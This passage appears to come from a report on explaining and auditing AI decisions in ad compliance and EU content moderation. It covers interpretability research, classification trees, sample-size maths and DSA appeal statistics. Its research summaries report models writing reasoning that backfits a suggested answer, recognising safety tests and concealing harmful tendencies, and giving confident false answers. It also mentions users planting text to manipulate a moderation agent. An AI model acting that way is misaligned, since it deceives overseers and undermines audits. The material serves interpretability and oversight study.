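The contributions to a feature add up. Suppose a "block" feature becomes active at 2.0 and receives 2.3 in total: 1.2 from "promise", 0.6 from "Tampa" and 0.5 from an error term, which nobody can interpret. Without "Tampa" it would receive 1.7 and stay inactive. The graph therefore predicts that suppressing the "Tampa" feature will change the verdict, and the firm can test this in the original model.

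In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) applied the method to Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from October 2024. When they asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, the graph contained a path from Dallas to Texas to Austin and a shortcut straight from Dallas to Austin. They then suppressed the Texas features and activated the California features from a similar prompt about Oakland. The model answered "Sacramento", which is good evidence that it had used the intermediate step.

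In the best-known example, the model correctly gave 95 as the sum of 36 and 59. When the researchers asked how it got the answer, it described the method taught in school, which is to add 6 and 9 to get 15, carry the 1, then add the tens. The graph instead showed two paths that were combined to give 95. One estimated the sum at about 92, and the other computed from the 6 and the 9 that the last digit had to be 5. The researchers suggest that the model learned to add and learned to explain addition through separate processes, the second by imitating explanations written by people. The school method is still a good justification of the answer, just as "promissory language" is a good justification for the block in Case A.

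In another example, closer to compliance work, the researchers asked the model for a calculation that depended on the cosine of 23,423, which it can't work out unaided, and told it what answer somebody else had got. The model wrote out steps that led to that answer. According to the graph, it had worked backwards from the answer to choose an intermediate result that would fit. When the researchers changed the suggested answer, the steps changed to match. An agent that already leans towards blocking an advertisement could build its argument from section 4.1 in the same way.

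### How often the method works

Lindsey and colleagues report that, by their own judgement, the graphs gave them satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they tried. They acknowledge that the published examples are successes and capture only a small part of what the model did. Without the error terms, the replacement model is also a poor copy of the original. The largest replacement for an 18-layer test model produced the same next token as the original on 50% of a varied set of prompts.

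The original method takes as given the model's attention, the process that moves information from one token to another. It therefore can't explain why the model attended to one word rather than another, which matters for audits. In the cosine example, the graph could not show why the model used the suggested answer. If the agent in Case A connected "guaranteed" with "Tampa" through attention, the graph might show the result without the reason. *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) has since extended the graphs to cover attention.

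The method also struggles to explain why something did not happen. Lindsey and colleagues studied a prompt that spelled "bomb" with the first letters of other words and asked how to make one. The model wrote the word and started to answer before it refused. The graph did not show why the features for refusing were inactive at first. The researchers had to compare several graphs, guess that the model had not yet connected "bomb" with the request to make one, and test the guess by activating a feature for making bombs. An examiner who wants to know why an agent did not reject a misleading advertisement faces the same kind of difficulty.

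### What a model can report about itself

In July 2026 Anthropic published *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, a study of which internal representations a model can put into words. Its main tool, the Jacobian lens, measures how a small change in the activations at one layer would affect the tokens the model produces then or later. The researchers averaged this effect over 1,000 prompts to get a matrix J for each layer, which they apply to an activation h:

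lens(h) = softmax(W · norm(J h))

Here norm rescales the result, W is the model's own table for turning its last layer into a score for each token, and softmax turns the scores into probabilities. The output ranks the words that the activation generally tends to make the model say, even if the model never says them in this case. When the researchers asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to count to five and introspect, its answer contained only the numbers, but the lens picked up other words, including "halfway" and "done".

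The lens reads a part of the model that the researchers call a workspace, after a theory of human consciousness, though they take no position on whether models have experiences. When they suppressed the workspace, a model still wrote fluently and made many simple inferences, but it struggled with more complex reasoning. Most of the model's processing happens outside the workspace. If the office's name makes an agent read a phrase more harshly without passing through the workspace, the agent may have no access to that influence and be unable to report it, even when answering honestly.

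The lens sometimes showed the words "fake" and "fictional" during safety tests, which suggests that the model had recognised the test. When the researchers removed these representations, the model could show harmful tendencies that it had otherwise concealed. This is another reason for a firm to make its test advertisements look real.

Unless researchers use an extended version, the lens finds only concepts that correspond to a single token, so it would miss "promissory claim," which is at least two. Its output is also mostly noise in the first third of the layers. The technique can be applied to models other than Anthropic's. *J-Space*, a post on Hugging Face, reproduces a small example on an open model.

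Another way to test self-reports is to plant an internal state in a model and ask the model about it. In October 2025 Jack Lindsey of Anthropic added the activation pattern for a concept to a model's activations and asked the model whether it noticed an injected thought. With the best settings, Claude Opus 4.1 detected and named the concept about 20% of the time. At that rate, an auditor could hardly rely on an agent's assurance that the office's name had no effect on it.

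A familiar name can also lead a model to give a wrong answer instead of declining. Claude 3.5 Haiku credited the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy with a famous paper he did not write. Lindsey and colleagues found that his name weakly activated features that normally signal a known answer and hold back a default refusal. When they suppressed these features, the model eventually declined to answer. An agent may similarly sound sure about a medicine or a fund because the name is familiar.

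### Negative results on sparse autoencoders

Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues (2026) give several reasons for caution in *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP*, a survey of 138 studies. They point out that a feature may predict a decision, offer a way to change it, or be part of how the model normally makes it, and that each of these claims needs its own test.

For prediction, simpler methods that use raw activations may do as well as those that use autoencoder features. Some studies found that classifiers built on features beat those built on raw activations, but in another study much of the apparent advantage disappeared once the researchers used a better raw-activation baseline. For changing behaviour, one benchmark measured how well methods made a model answer relevantly in a chosen language. A method using raw activations scored 84.5, and the corresponding method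 using autoencoder features scored 42.3. The two methods intervened at different layers, so the features may not account for the whole gap.

It is also uncertain whether autoencoders find the right features. In an experiment with 128 artificial features, a common type of autoencoder recovered 98.4% of them when it could use 20 features at a time, but only 23.4% when it could use 50. Researchers can't make this comparison on a real language model because nobody knows its true features. In several other tests, autoencoders for models with randomised weights got interpretability scores similar to those for trained models. A high score therefore doesn't show that a feature reflects anything the model has learned.

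An intervention can change a model's answer without showing how the model normally reaches it. The survey describes a case in which editing a model's activations changed its answer through a route that was normally dormant. Similarly, if strengthening a "Tampa" feature makes an agent block more advertisements, this shows that the feature can affect verdicts, not that it did so in Case A. Conversely, a feature may have contributed to a verdict even if suppressing it changes nothing, because the model may have another route to the same verdict. For example, deleting "guaranteed" changes nothing if the agent also blocks everything from Tampa.

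### What a deployer can do today

The firm in Case A rents its model and sees only the text it produces, so it can't use any of these methods itself. It could ask the vendor to use them, or switch to an open-weight model. Researchers have already published sparse autoencoders for some models in the Gemma, Qwen and Llama families, so a firm using one of those models wouldn't have to pay to train its own, though the published autoencoders may fit poorly if the firm trains the model further. Studying an open model as a stand-in for the rented one would be unwise, because equally accurate models can produce their verdicts in different ways.

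Probes are practical to run on every decision, but attribution graphs are not. Ameisen and colleagues warn that training the replacement model can take considerable cost and effort up front. Each graph then explains only one token of output, and even a pruned graph often has hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of connections for a person to interpret. Suppose an expert needs an hour per graph and a quarter of the graphs are useful. A usable account of one token would then take four hours of expert work on average. At that rate, a firm might investigate a handful of disputed advertisements a year, and a platform could cover almost none of its decisions. An agent's run also contains many tokens and several calls to the model, and the token "Block" may just repeat a conclusion the agent reached much earlier.

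Even perfect tools would leave a gap between a feature and a legal category. Whether an advertisement is misleading depends on its audience, the fund's actual returns and how regulators read the rule, and some of this is not in the text. A feature that researchers label "misleading" reflects patterns in the model's training data, including everyday uses of the word. The model probably has more than one such feature. When Lindsey and colleagues studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku refuses harmful requests, they found several dozen influential features in a number of loose groups, even though the developer had trained the model specifically to refuse them.

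Internal methods are therefore most useful for suggesting what to test. The firm could compare the features active in wrongly blocked advertisements with those active in correctly passed ones. If it found a feature that responds to the names of offices, it could swap those names in the text and check whether the decision changes. An examiner can understand that evidence without accepting any claims about features.

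### Rudin's argument for interpretable models

In 2019 the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argued that organisations should use interpretable models for high-stakes decisions instead of trying to explain opaque ones. An explanation that matched an opaque model perfectly would be equivalent to the model, so nobody would need the original. Any simpler explanation must be wrong in some cases. If it is right 90% of the time, a person affected by a decision can't tell whether the explanation of their case is among the 10% that are wrong.

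Rudin also argued that organisations don't have to give up accuracy to use simple models, which often do about as well as complex ones on data in tables with meaningful columns. Her main example was a short list of rules based on age, sex and criminal record, which predicted rearrest about as accurately as COMPAS, a proprietary tool used in American courts.

Her first argument applies to advertisements as much as to arrests. Her second is harder to apply because advertisements don't come as tables of data. A person or a system has to decide whether "you cannot lose" counts as a promise before a simple rule can be applied, and keyword filters do this badly.

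### A tree of questions

In *ACT*, Grari, Arni and colleagues (2025) try to keep Rudin's readable structure while using a language model to read the text. Their Agentic Classification Tree consists of yes-or-no questions in ordinary language, and each answer leads to another question or to a verdict.

The method learns its questions from labelled examples. It starts with a generic question, whether the text belongs to the positive class, and has a language model answer it for every example. It then measures how mixed the resulting groups are with the Gini impurity:

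Gini = 1 − Σ p(k)²

Here p(k) is the share of the group with label k. Suppose principals blocked 50 of 100 advertisements, so the impurity is 0.50. The model answers yes to "Does it promise a return?" for 40 of them, and the principals blocked 36 of those. That group's impurity is 1 − 0.9² − 0.1² = 0.18. The other 60 include 14 blocked advertisements and have an impurity of 0.36. The average impurity, weighted by group size, is 0.29, down from 0.50, so the question separates the advertisements fairly well.

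Next, a language model compares the examples the question sorted correctly with those it got wrong, and suggests a better question. The method repeats this step up to 20 times in the reported tests, keeps the question with the lowest impurity, and then repeats the process within each group. In a medical example, the generic question became one about severe symptoms such as weight loss or a high fever, and then one about coughing up blood.

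Grari and colleagues tested the method on five tasks with four small language models. The table gives average accuracy. For each tree, it shows the better of the two reported settings, which favours the trees slightly. RuleFit is an older method that builds rules from word frequencies without a language model.

| Task | Best optimised prompt | RuleFit | Tree of questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tuberculosis or allergic sinusitis | 65.1% | 80.2% | 72.8% |
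| Spam | 97.2% | 97.0% | 99.0% |
| Attempts to get round a chatbot's safety rules | 91.4% | 96.8% | 93.4% |
| Bank customers who leave | 54.1% | 63.0% | 65.2% |
| Positive or negative film reviews | 95.2% | 75.2% | 95.1% |

The trees matched or beat ordinary prompting, so readable questions did not reduce accuracy here. RuleFit did better on two of the five tasks, which gives Rudin's second argument some support even for text. But its rules are hard to read; one checks whether the weight of the word "nasal" is at most 0.238. With GPT-4.1 mini, the strongest of the four language models, the tree outperformed RuleFit on every task.

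The deeper medical trees used about three questions per patient, none longer than 155 characters. A principal could read a whole path of that length in under a minute. She could also spot a bad question, which could stay hidden in an agent. For example, if the old advertisements came with the office's name and only Tampa had used the word "guaranteed", the method might produce the question "Does this come from the Tampa office?"

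A question that separates the examples well may still be the wrong one legally. Coughing up blood distinguishes tuberculosis from sinusitis, but it would be less useful for distinguishing it from other lung diseases. A compliance team should probably write its own questions from Rule 2210 and use the learned ones to find what it has overlooked.

### Who answers the questions?

An opaque model still produces the answer to each question in the tree, and Grari and colleagues concede that these answers may be hallucinated or inconsistent. Suppose one question is whether an advertisement promises a return, and the model's input is the whole submission, including the word "Tampa". That name could wrongly push the answer towards yes, and the path through the tree would still look sound.

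With the tree, a simple program still derives the verdict from the answers, so nothing can affect the verdict except through them. At that level the stated reason is the cause of the verdict, which is not true of an agent that writes a verdict and a reason. Only the model's route to each answer remains unexplained, and that is a smaller problem and easier to check. Principals could review 200 answers to the question about promises and measure how often the model gets it wrong. They could then repeat the office swap for that question alone.

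Errors also add up across questions. If the model answers each question correctly 95% of the time and the errors are independent, it gets three in a row right only 86% of the time. A firm can reduce these errors by using the model for fewer questions. A program can check whether the return figure matches the fund database and whether the piece is marked for retail investors, which may leave the model only the question about promises. The firm can send doubtful answers to a principal.

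### Controlling what each step receives

NormCode (Guan, Li and colleagues, 2025) is a language for writing an AI workflow as a plan. Each step receives only the inputs that the plan passes to it, which is meant to limit the influence of irrelevant information. Every step has a number, such as 1.3.2, and the system logs its inputs and outputs. The plan also separates steps that call a language model from mechanical ones, such as combining two lists, so an auditor can see which steps involved judgement.

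In Case A, a plan could remove the office's name, extract the claims about returns, and pass only these claims and section 4.1 to the step that judges them. The name then can't affect the judgement directly. This is better protection than a chain of thought that doesn't mention Tampa, because a chain of thought can omit something that influenced the decision. Other clues to the office, such as a house style, could still get through. Isolation can also remove something that matters. If the extraction step drops the "not" before "guaranteed", the next step will judge the wrong claim and have no means of detecting the error.

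The evidence for NormCode is thin. Guan and colleagues ran NormCode's own compiler as a plan of about 50 steps, and they used the system to add numbers of up to 150 digits with 100% accuracy. The addition relied on ordinary Python code that the system generated, so it provides little evidence of how well the system would judge an advertisement. The language model could reason poorly at every step of a plan that is perfectly logged. The researchers acknowledge a similar limit in the compiler, which "validates structure, not intent". They had yet to compare NormCode with other frameworks. They also consider it a poor fit for work that needs instant answers, which would rule out some moderation. Using NormCode can also make programs longer, with ten lines growing to 30.

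For the pharmacist in Case B, the questions in a tree could be whether the post names a prescription medicine, offers to sell it, and gives a place to buy it. The platform could put the answers in its statement of reasons, and she could dispute only the answer about selling. But she also told patients in the post to ask before switching back to the medicine, which looks more like advice than a sale. If no question covers a post's purpose, that sentence will not affect the tree's decision, however well the model interprets it.

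## Auditing many decisions at once

Even if the pharmacist in Case B appeals and gets her post back, the platform won't know how many other posts about medicines its agent wrongly removed. To find out, it needs an audit of outcomes, in which reviewers sample past decisions, judge each one under the rule in force at the time, and count the wrong ones.

Reviewers can do this without knowing what caused any of the decisions. But an error rate can't replace an explanation. If 2% of removals are wrong, the pharmacist still doesn't know whether hers is one of them, and even a perfect explanation of her removal wouldn't show how often removals are wrong. The audit can show the platform where to look for causes. If a third of the errors involve posts by pharmacists, the platform should next test how the agent treats pharmacists.

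### How many decisions to check

To estimate an error rate from a random sample, an auditor needs about this many decisions:

n = z²p(1 − p) / d²

Here p is the error rate she expects, d is the margin of error she will accept, and z depends on how confident she wants to be. For 95% confidence, z is 1.96. If she expects 2% of decisions to be wrong and wants to be within half a percentage point:

n = 1.96² × 0.02 × 0.98 / 0.005² ≈ 3,012

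If an auditor finds about 60 wrong decisions in a sample of 3,012, she can report an error rate of 2%, plus or minus half a percentage point, with 95% confidence. The confidence level means that if she repeated the audit many times with new samples, about 95% of the ranges she reported would contain the true rate.

Halving the margin of error to a quarter of a point quadruples the required sample, to about 12,000 decisions. The auditor also has to guess the error rate before she starts. If the true rate is 5%, she needs about 7,300 decisions for the original half-point margin, so it is worth estimating the rate from a small pilot sample first.

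The required sample size depends little on the total number of decisions. A platform that makes 10 million decisions a day needs the same sample of 3,012 as one that makes a million. A broker-dealer that checks 10,000 advertisements a year needs fewer, about 2,315, because the sample is a large part of the total. That is still a lot of work for a compliance team, but about 700 advertisements are enough if the firm accepts a margin of error of one percentage point.

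### Which errors to count

An agent can remove a post that it should have left up, or leave up one that it should have removed. Suppose an agent checks 1,000,000 posts, of which 10,000 illegally offer medicines. It removes 9,000 posts, 8,000 of them correctly. Three measures describe its performance:

- **Precision** is the share of removals that were correct: 8,000 of 9,000, or 89%.
- **Recall** is the share of violating posts that the agent removed: 8,000 of 10,000, or 80%.
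- **Accuracy** is the share of all decisions that were correct: 997,000 of 1,000,000, or 99.7%.

Accuracy is nearly useless here, since an agent that removed nothing would score 99%. The pharmacist cares about precision, and a patient who might buy fake tablets cares about recall.

Precision is easier to estimate than recall because the auditor only has to sample removals. For recall, she also has to find violations among the posts the agent left up. In this example, 2,000 of those 991,000 posts are violations, so a random sample of 3,012 would contain about six. She could search more efficiently by sampling heavily from posts that mention medicines and lightly from the rest. The firm in Case A likewise has to sample the advertisements its agent passed as well as the ones it blocked.

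Reviewers make mistakes too, and these matter most when the agent's errors are rare. If the true error rate is 2% and reviewers wrongly object to 1% of the correct decisions, the audit will measure an error rate of about 3%. A larger sample won't fix this. A second review of every supposed error will help, and only about 90 of the 3,012 decisions need one. Reviewers should also judge each post before reading the agent's reason for removing it, since a fluent reason may persuade them.

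### Rare languages and groups

An overall error rate can hide a much higher one in a small group. Suppose 1% of the posts a platform removes are in Danish. If the agent was wrong to remove 10% of these and 1.9% of the others, the overall error rate is about 2%.

A random sample of 3,012 removals would include about 30 in Danish, with three errors among them on average. The margin of error for so few posts is about 11 percentage points, so the auditor could not distinguish a serious problem from chance. To estimate the Danish error rate to within two points, she needs about 865 Danish removals. A random sample would need about 86,500 removals to include that many, so she should sample the Danish ones separately.

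She then has to weight the results when she combines them. If she pooled the 865 Danish removals with 3,012 others, she would get an error rate of 3.7%, because Danish posts would make up 22% of her sample but are only 1% of the platform's removals.

Separate samples for all 24 official EU languages would take about 20,800 reviews at the same expected error rate and margin. A large platform can manage that many if it has reviewers who read the languages. Groups such as pharmacists need their own samples for the same reason, but the platform first has to identify which authors belong to the group, which is harder than detecting a language.

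### The EU database of statements of reasons

Online platforms in the EU, except small companies, must send their statements of reasons to a public database as well as to the users concerned. The European Commission set up the database so that outsiders could scrutinise moderation decisions. It contains far more decisions than any auditor could sample, but not the posts themselves.

In *Trading nuance for scale?*, Papaevangelou and Votta (2025) analysed 439 million statements that eight large platforms submitted to the database between 25 September 2023 and 25 January 2024. They compared how the platforms found the content, how quickly they acted, and in which countries the restrictions applied. They also adjusted for the number of users and checked the statements against the platforms' own transparency reports. The rates in the last column below are calculated from their counts.

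| Platform | Statements in four months | Statements per 1,000 monthly users |
|---|---|---|
| TikTok | 235.1 million | 1,881 |
| Facebook | 95.8 million | 370 |
| Pinterest | 72.7 million | 586 |
| YouTube | 22.1 million | 53 |
| Instagram | 11.2 million | 43 |
| Snapchat | 1.4 million | 14 |
| X | 0.6 million | 5 |
| LinkedIn | 0.05 million | 1 |

TikTok submitted about 390 times as many statements per user as X. A platform can have a high count because it has strict rules, moderates small things such as comments, or reports more conscientiously. The difference therefore doesn't mean that TikTok's users break the rules 390 times as often, or that TikTok makes more mistakes.

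Papaevangelou and Votta found that platforms made the vast majority of decisions automatically, and applied 99% of them across the whole EU or the slightly larger European Economic Area. Only TikTok, YouTube and X reported a meaningful number of restrictions for particular countries. Decisions took longer when people had found the content. TikTok's median delay was more than 30 days for restrictions that applied only in France. Automation may not fully explain the difference in speed, because platforms probably leave the harder cases to people.

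The figures for X are unreliable. In the database, X reported that people made all its decisions, and made them the same day they found the content, but its transparency reports mentioned automated tools. Papaevangelou and Votta summarise earlier studies that found the same contradiction. Dergacheva and colleagues noticed it in 2023 from a single day of data. Drolsbach and Pröllochs then studied 156 million statements from the database's first two months, and Kaushal and colleagues studied 131 million from November 2023. Trujillo and colleagues, who analysed the first 100 days, found that X had submitted 466,000 statements while reporting over 2 million moderation actions for the same period. Platforms write the entries themselves, so researchers can catch a false one only when it conflicts with something else the platform has published.

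Researchers can't calculate an error rate from the database because a statement contains neither the post nor a link to it, so they can't judge whether the removal was right. The platforms in the study did not report the language of the content, which the DSA does not require, so researchers can't use the database to check whether Danish posts fare worse than English ones. The grounds given are often too vague to be informative. Papaevangelou and Votta conclude that the statements justify decisions without explaining how platforms made them. Their data predate Meta's move to language models by more than two years.

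The database is better for tracking changes in volume. *Ugennemsigtige rapporter peger på huller i techgiganters indholdsmoderation* (2026), a Danish review of platforms' transparency reports by the Center for sociale medier, tech og demokrati, cites an analysis of the database by the organisation Digitalt Ansvar. The analysis found that Meta reduced its moderation on Instagram in the EU by 74% during 2025. A drop that large is worth investigating, but the count alone can't show whether Meta made fewer mistakes or missed more violations.

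### The platforms' own accuracy figures

The DSA also requires platforms to publish the accuracy and error rate of their automated moderation, according to the European Commission. Platforms used to choose their own formats, so their reports were hard to compare. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2024/2835* (2024) introduced a common template. Very large platforms, those with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, must complete it every six months and give the accuracy, precision and recall of their automated systems for each official language. The first reports in this format covered July to December 2025 and were due by the end of February 2026.

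TikTok reported removing about 112 million items in those six months, 93.8% of them automatically and without prior human review, according to Mobile Marketing Reads' *TikTok EU users reach 178 million*. TikTok also reported that 97.6% of the automated decisions were later confirmed as accurate. If that is a fair estimate of precision, about 2.5 million of the roughly 105 million automated removals were wrong.

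That number is hard to reconcile with the outcomes of TikTok's appeals. In *DSA Appeals, By the Numbers*, Maynard compiled the platforms' reports for the same half-year and found that TikTok had reversed its decision in 46.2% of 15.4 million complaints, or about 7.1 million cases. This is almost three times the number of errors that the accuracy figure implies.

Both figures could still be correct, because they cover different decisions. Users can also complain about account bans, reduced reach and TikTok's refusal to remove something they reported. The Center for sociale medier, tech og demokrati calculated that TikTok took about 293,000 measures per million EU users each month, or around 313 million in half a year, far more than the 112 million removals. But if most of the reversals concerned removals, 97.6% would be too high. Whether it is too high also depends on what "confirmed" means.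 If a platform counts a removal as accurate unless somebody successfully appeals, it will count every mistaken removal that nobody appeals as accurate.

The Danish centre reviewed the new reports of eight social media platforms and found that they had put 240 million moderation decisions into unclear "other" categories. Snapchat put 91% of its decisions there, Facebook 70% and Instagram 49%. An auditor can't check whether an agent is worse at judging posts about medicines if the platform files those decisions under "other".

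None of the eight platforms has moderators for all of the EU's 24 official languages. LinkedIn, X and Pinterest have no Danish-speaking moderators, and TikTok has cut its Danish-speaking moderators from 27 to 11 since 2023. A platform without Danish-speaking moderators would have to hire outsiders to measure its error rate in Danish properly. If it used a second language model to judge the sample instead, both models might misread the same posts.

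### HateAid's evidence of unlabelled automation

Between April 2024 and July 2025, HateAid, a German organisation that supports people who face abuse online, reported 301 items to Facebook, Instagram, TikTok, YouTube and X. Its lawyers considered all of them very likely to be illegal. HateAid's *Rights without reach* found that the platforms removed 57% of the items, even after HateAid had used internal complaints and outside dispute bodies. This was in effect a small test of recall. HateAid points out that its sample is not representative, and its lawyers' opinion is not a court ruling. But the platforms cannot claim they were unaware of the content they left up, because HateAid had reported every item.

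The test also produced evidence about automation. Article 16 of the DSA requires platforms to tell people who report illegal content if they used automated means to decide on the report. Article 20 bars platforms from deciding complaints solely by automated means. In 2024, TikTok answered 62% of the reports it processed and 76% of the complaints after exactly 30 minutes. Many of its other answers came at exact multiples of 30 minutes, such as 1 day, 7 hours and 30 minutes. In 2025, 36% of reports still fitted the 30-minute pattern. TikTok never mentioned automation in its answers. X decided 30% of reports in under 10 minutes and 9% in under five, also without mentioning automation.

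The platforms' transparency reports describe the process differently. TikTok's report states that an automated system first checks whether reported content breaks the platform's own guidelines, and that a person considers the law only if the system finds no violation. HateAid did not accept this as an excuse for leaving out the label. X's report states that people oversee the review of all reports and complaints, but HateAid questioned how they could do that within a few minutes.

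The evidence suggests automation but doesn't prove it. A system that sends out answers in batches every half hour could produce TikTok's pattern whoever made the decisions. X's speed is also inconclusive, because a moderator can read a short insult in seconds if the queue is empty. But TikTok's description confirms that automation can decide some reports, and HateAid received no label on any of its reports. The complaints are more serious, because a label would not be enough for them. TikTok's internal logs, which HateAid can't access, could settle both questions if they record who or what made each decision and when.

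### Independent audits under Article 37

Article 37 of the DSA requires very large platforms and search engines to pay for an independent audit at least once a year and to give the auditors access to all relevant data. The auditors check whether the company has met its obligations, including the duty to send statements of reasons. They issue an opinion that is positive, positive with comments, or negative, and recommend changes unless it is fully positive.

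According to the accounting firm KPMG, the first round of audits, for 2023/24, covered 17 platforms and two search engines. Six more platforms needed audits the following year. Two of these, the marketplace Temu and the pornography site XNXX, had published no audit report by December 2025.

A good audit result on statements of reasons would not show users that the removals were correct. Suppose an auditor samples 3,012 statements and finds that every one gives the facts, cites a clause and explains how to appeal. The platform has met the formal requirements of Article 17, even if 60 of the removals were wrong. The auditor would have to read the posts to find those errors. To check that the stated facts were the ones the platform had "relied on", she would also have to test what caused the decisions, for example by rerunning the agent on some of the posts without the account's old strikes.

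An audit could conclusively test the label on automation. The auditor can compare each statement with the log entry for the same decision and count the cases where the log lists no human reviewer and the statement doesn't mention automation. If she finds none in a random sample of 300 decisions, she can be 95% confident that the true rate of such omissions is below about 1%.

### What reversals measure

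The European Commission's *Two years of Digital Services Act allows 50 million content moderation decisions* (February 2026) announced that platforms had reversed almost 50 million decisions about users' content or accounts in two years. The Commission presented this as a success for users' rights. Users had appealed 165 million decisions through the platforms' internal systems, and the platforms reversed 30% of them.

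The announcement does not include the total number of decisions, but it must be in the billions. The eight platforms that Papaevangelou and Votta studied submitted 439 million statements in four months. At that rate they would submit about 2.6 billion in two years, and 50 million reversals would be roughly 2% of that. The comparison is rough because volumes have changed since then and the Commission's figure covers more platforms.

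The reversal rate for challenged decisions is easy to mistake for the error rate across all decisions. According to an earlier Commission figure, TikTok and Meta reversed 35% of the 16 million removals that users challenged in the second half of 2024. The trade site PPC Land reported this figure but misread it as meaning that the companies had found more than a third of all their moderation decisions unjustified.

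Maynard is more careful but still calls the reversal rate the closest thing the DSA offers to a self-graded error rate. A hypothetical example shows why it is a poor measure of error. Suppose a platform removes 1,000,000 posts, 20,000 of them wrongly. Users appeal 10% of the wrong removals and 0.5% of the right ones. Of the appealed removals, the platform reverses 80% of the wrong ones and, by mistake, 5% of the right ones.

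| | Wrong removals | Right removals | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Removals | 20,000 | 980,000 | 1,000,000 |
| Appeals | 2,000 | 4,900 | 6,900 |
| Reversals | 1,600 | 245 | 1,845 |

The platform reverses 26.7% of appealed removals, which amounts to 0.18% of all removals. The first figure is more than 13 times the true error rate of 2%, and the second is less than a tenth of it. 245 of the reversals restore posts that break the rules, while 18,400 wrong removals are never corrected.

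Changes in the reversal rate are hard to interpret too. The next table changes one assumption at a time.

| Change | True error rate | Reversals as a share of appeals | Reversals as a share of removals |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2% | 26.7% | 0.18% |
| Authors appeal wrong removals twice as often | 2% | 38.7% | 0.34% |
| The agent makes twice as many wrong removals | 4% | 39.1% | 0.34% |
| The platform reverses only 40% of the wrong removals that authors appeal | 2% | 15.1% | 0.10% |

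Nobody could tell from published reversal figures whether the agent was wrongly removing posts twice as often or the people who wrote those posts had become twice as likely to appeal. A platform can also lower its reversal rate by handling appeals badly.

The real figures vary enough to make such effects plausible. In Maynard's data for the second half of 2025, platforms reversed their decisions in 39.1% of the 45.3 million complaints with a known outcome. The rate was 9.6% at YouTube and 93.5% at the online shop SHEIN. YouTube may make fewer mistakes, receive more hopeless complaints or be more reluctant to admit errors. It also issued about 1.5 million suspensions for clearly unfounded complaints, which could discourage people with valid ones. SHEIN's reversals may include listings that it was right to remove but restored after the seller supplied a missing safety certificate.

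The same number of successful appeals can give different success rates, depending on whether duplicate appeals are counted. Automattic, which owns the blogging platform Tumblr, reported 3,488 successful user appeals for that half-year, or 42% of those it received. Excluding 865 duplicates from the appeals received raises the rate to 47%.

Disputes that reach an outside body are an even more selective sample. The European Commission reported that these bodies overturned the platform's decision in 52% of the Facebook, Instagram and TikTok cases they closed in the first half of 2025. Maynard found that, across all very large platforms in the second half of the year, 85.5% of 7,770 decided disputes went against the platform. But users submitted only about one such dispute for every 3,000 internal complaints that platforms decided, so these cases provide very little evidence about the average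 removal.

To measure its error rate, a platform has to draw a random sample from all its removals, including the ones nobody appealed. At five minutes per review, a sample of 3,012 removals would take about 250 hours to check, which is very little work compared with the 15.4 million complaints that TikTok handled in six months.

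## Appeal, human review and repair

The pharmacist in Case B receives the platform's notice on 6 October and believes the agent misread her post. She was telling patients that a shortage had ended, but the notice describes the post as an offer to sell. She can complain to the platform, take the dispute to an outside body or sue. None of these routes requires anyone to find out why the agent removed the post, so she may get it back while the fault that caused the removal remains.

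### The complaint

Article 20 of the EU's Digital Services Act gives a user whose post was removed at least six months to complain, starting on the day the platform informed them. They can complain online for free. Users can also complain about reduced visibility, suspended accounts and lost earnings, and people who reported a post can complain if the platform leaves it up. Most small platforms are exempt.

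Under the text published by the Council of the European Union, the platform must reverse its decision without undue delay if the complaint gives sufficient grounds to think that the post is lawful and within the platform's terms. Otherwise, it must send the user a reasoned decision and explain how to take the dispute further. It must decide complaints "under the supervision of appropriately qualified staff" and may not rely solely on automated means. This restriction applies even to minor decisions, unlike the one in Article 22 of the GDPR.

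The pharmacist writes that she sells nothing through the platform, that nobody can buy methylphenidate without a prescription, and that her post told some patients to ask before switching. She attaches the medicines regulator's notice of the shortage. The agent had only the post. Her case is still arguable, because clause 4.2 also covers offers by licensed pharmacies and she gave her address.

### Meta's commitments on appeals

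Facebook and Instagram users could appeal moderation decisions but, according to TechCentral.ie, could not give reasons for their objections. The European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok and Meta in breach of their transparency obligations* (October 2025) stated that Meta appeared to be failing to let users challenge these decisions effectively.

On 30 November 2026 the Commission made commitments from Meta legally binding. The Brussels Times reported that Meta has until the end of March 2027 to add a text box where users can explain their complaint and to let them attach up to three files. Meta also agreed to make its tool for reporting illegal content reachable within two clicks, down from between 11 and 20, and to drop prompts urging users to consult a lawyer first.

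The Commission closed this part of its investigation without a final finding that Meta had broken the law, so Meta avoided a possible fine of up to 6% of its worldwide turnover. In Fakti.bg's *Meta avoids EU fine but changes Facebook and Instagram*, a Meta spokesperson described the changes as the result of constructive discussions and said they would give users more detailed appeal options.

The text box is a bigger improvement than it sounds, because without it a reviewer has only the post and the clause. That is no more information than the agent had, so the appeal is little more than a second reading. However, the reported commitments cover what users can submit, not who reads it. If an agent reads the box first, some users will fill it with text designed to manipulate the agent.

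### The outside body

Suppose the platform rejects the pharmacist's complaint on 17 October. Article 21 lets her take the dispute to any certified out-of-court body that covers it. These bodies must be independent of platforms and users, and may not link their members' pay to the outcome. She pays nothing or a nominal fee. If she wins, the platform pays the body's fees and reimburses her reasonable expenses. If she loses, she does not have to pay the platform's costs unless she clearly acted in bad faith. The body normally has 90 days to decide, or up to 180 in highly complex disputes. Its decision does not bind either side, and she can go to court at any stage.

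Appeals Centre Europe is one such body. According to its *Transparency Report* (2026), it asks the platform for the content, and its staff decide, with reference to human rights, whether the platform applied its own policies correctly.

The Centre does not accept disputes about illegal content. The pharmacist can use it because her notice cites clause 4.2 of the platform's terms. If the notice had cited the EU ban on advertising prescription medicines instead, she would have needed a different body, even if the agent, the post and the mistake were the same.

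Between April 2025 and March 2026 the Centre made about 10,300 decisions. It had the content in only 2,907 of these cases, and overturned the platform's decision in 59% of those. In the other 7,378 the platform did not supply the content, so the Centre decided for the user by default. Counting these defaults as overturned decisions would raise the share to 88%. The 85.5% that Maynard reported for all outside bodies may therefore partly reflect how often platforms fail to send content.

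The Centre overturned 65 of the 100 decisions it reviewed to remove posts under rules on restricted goods and services, the category closest to Case B. It agreed with the platform in all 19 complaints it reviewed about such content being left up. This suggests that platforms are too strict in this category, although users choose which disputes to send and 19 is a small number.

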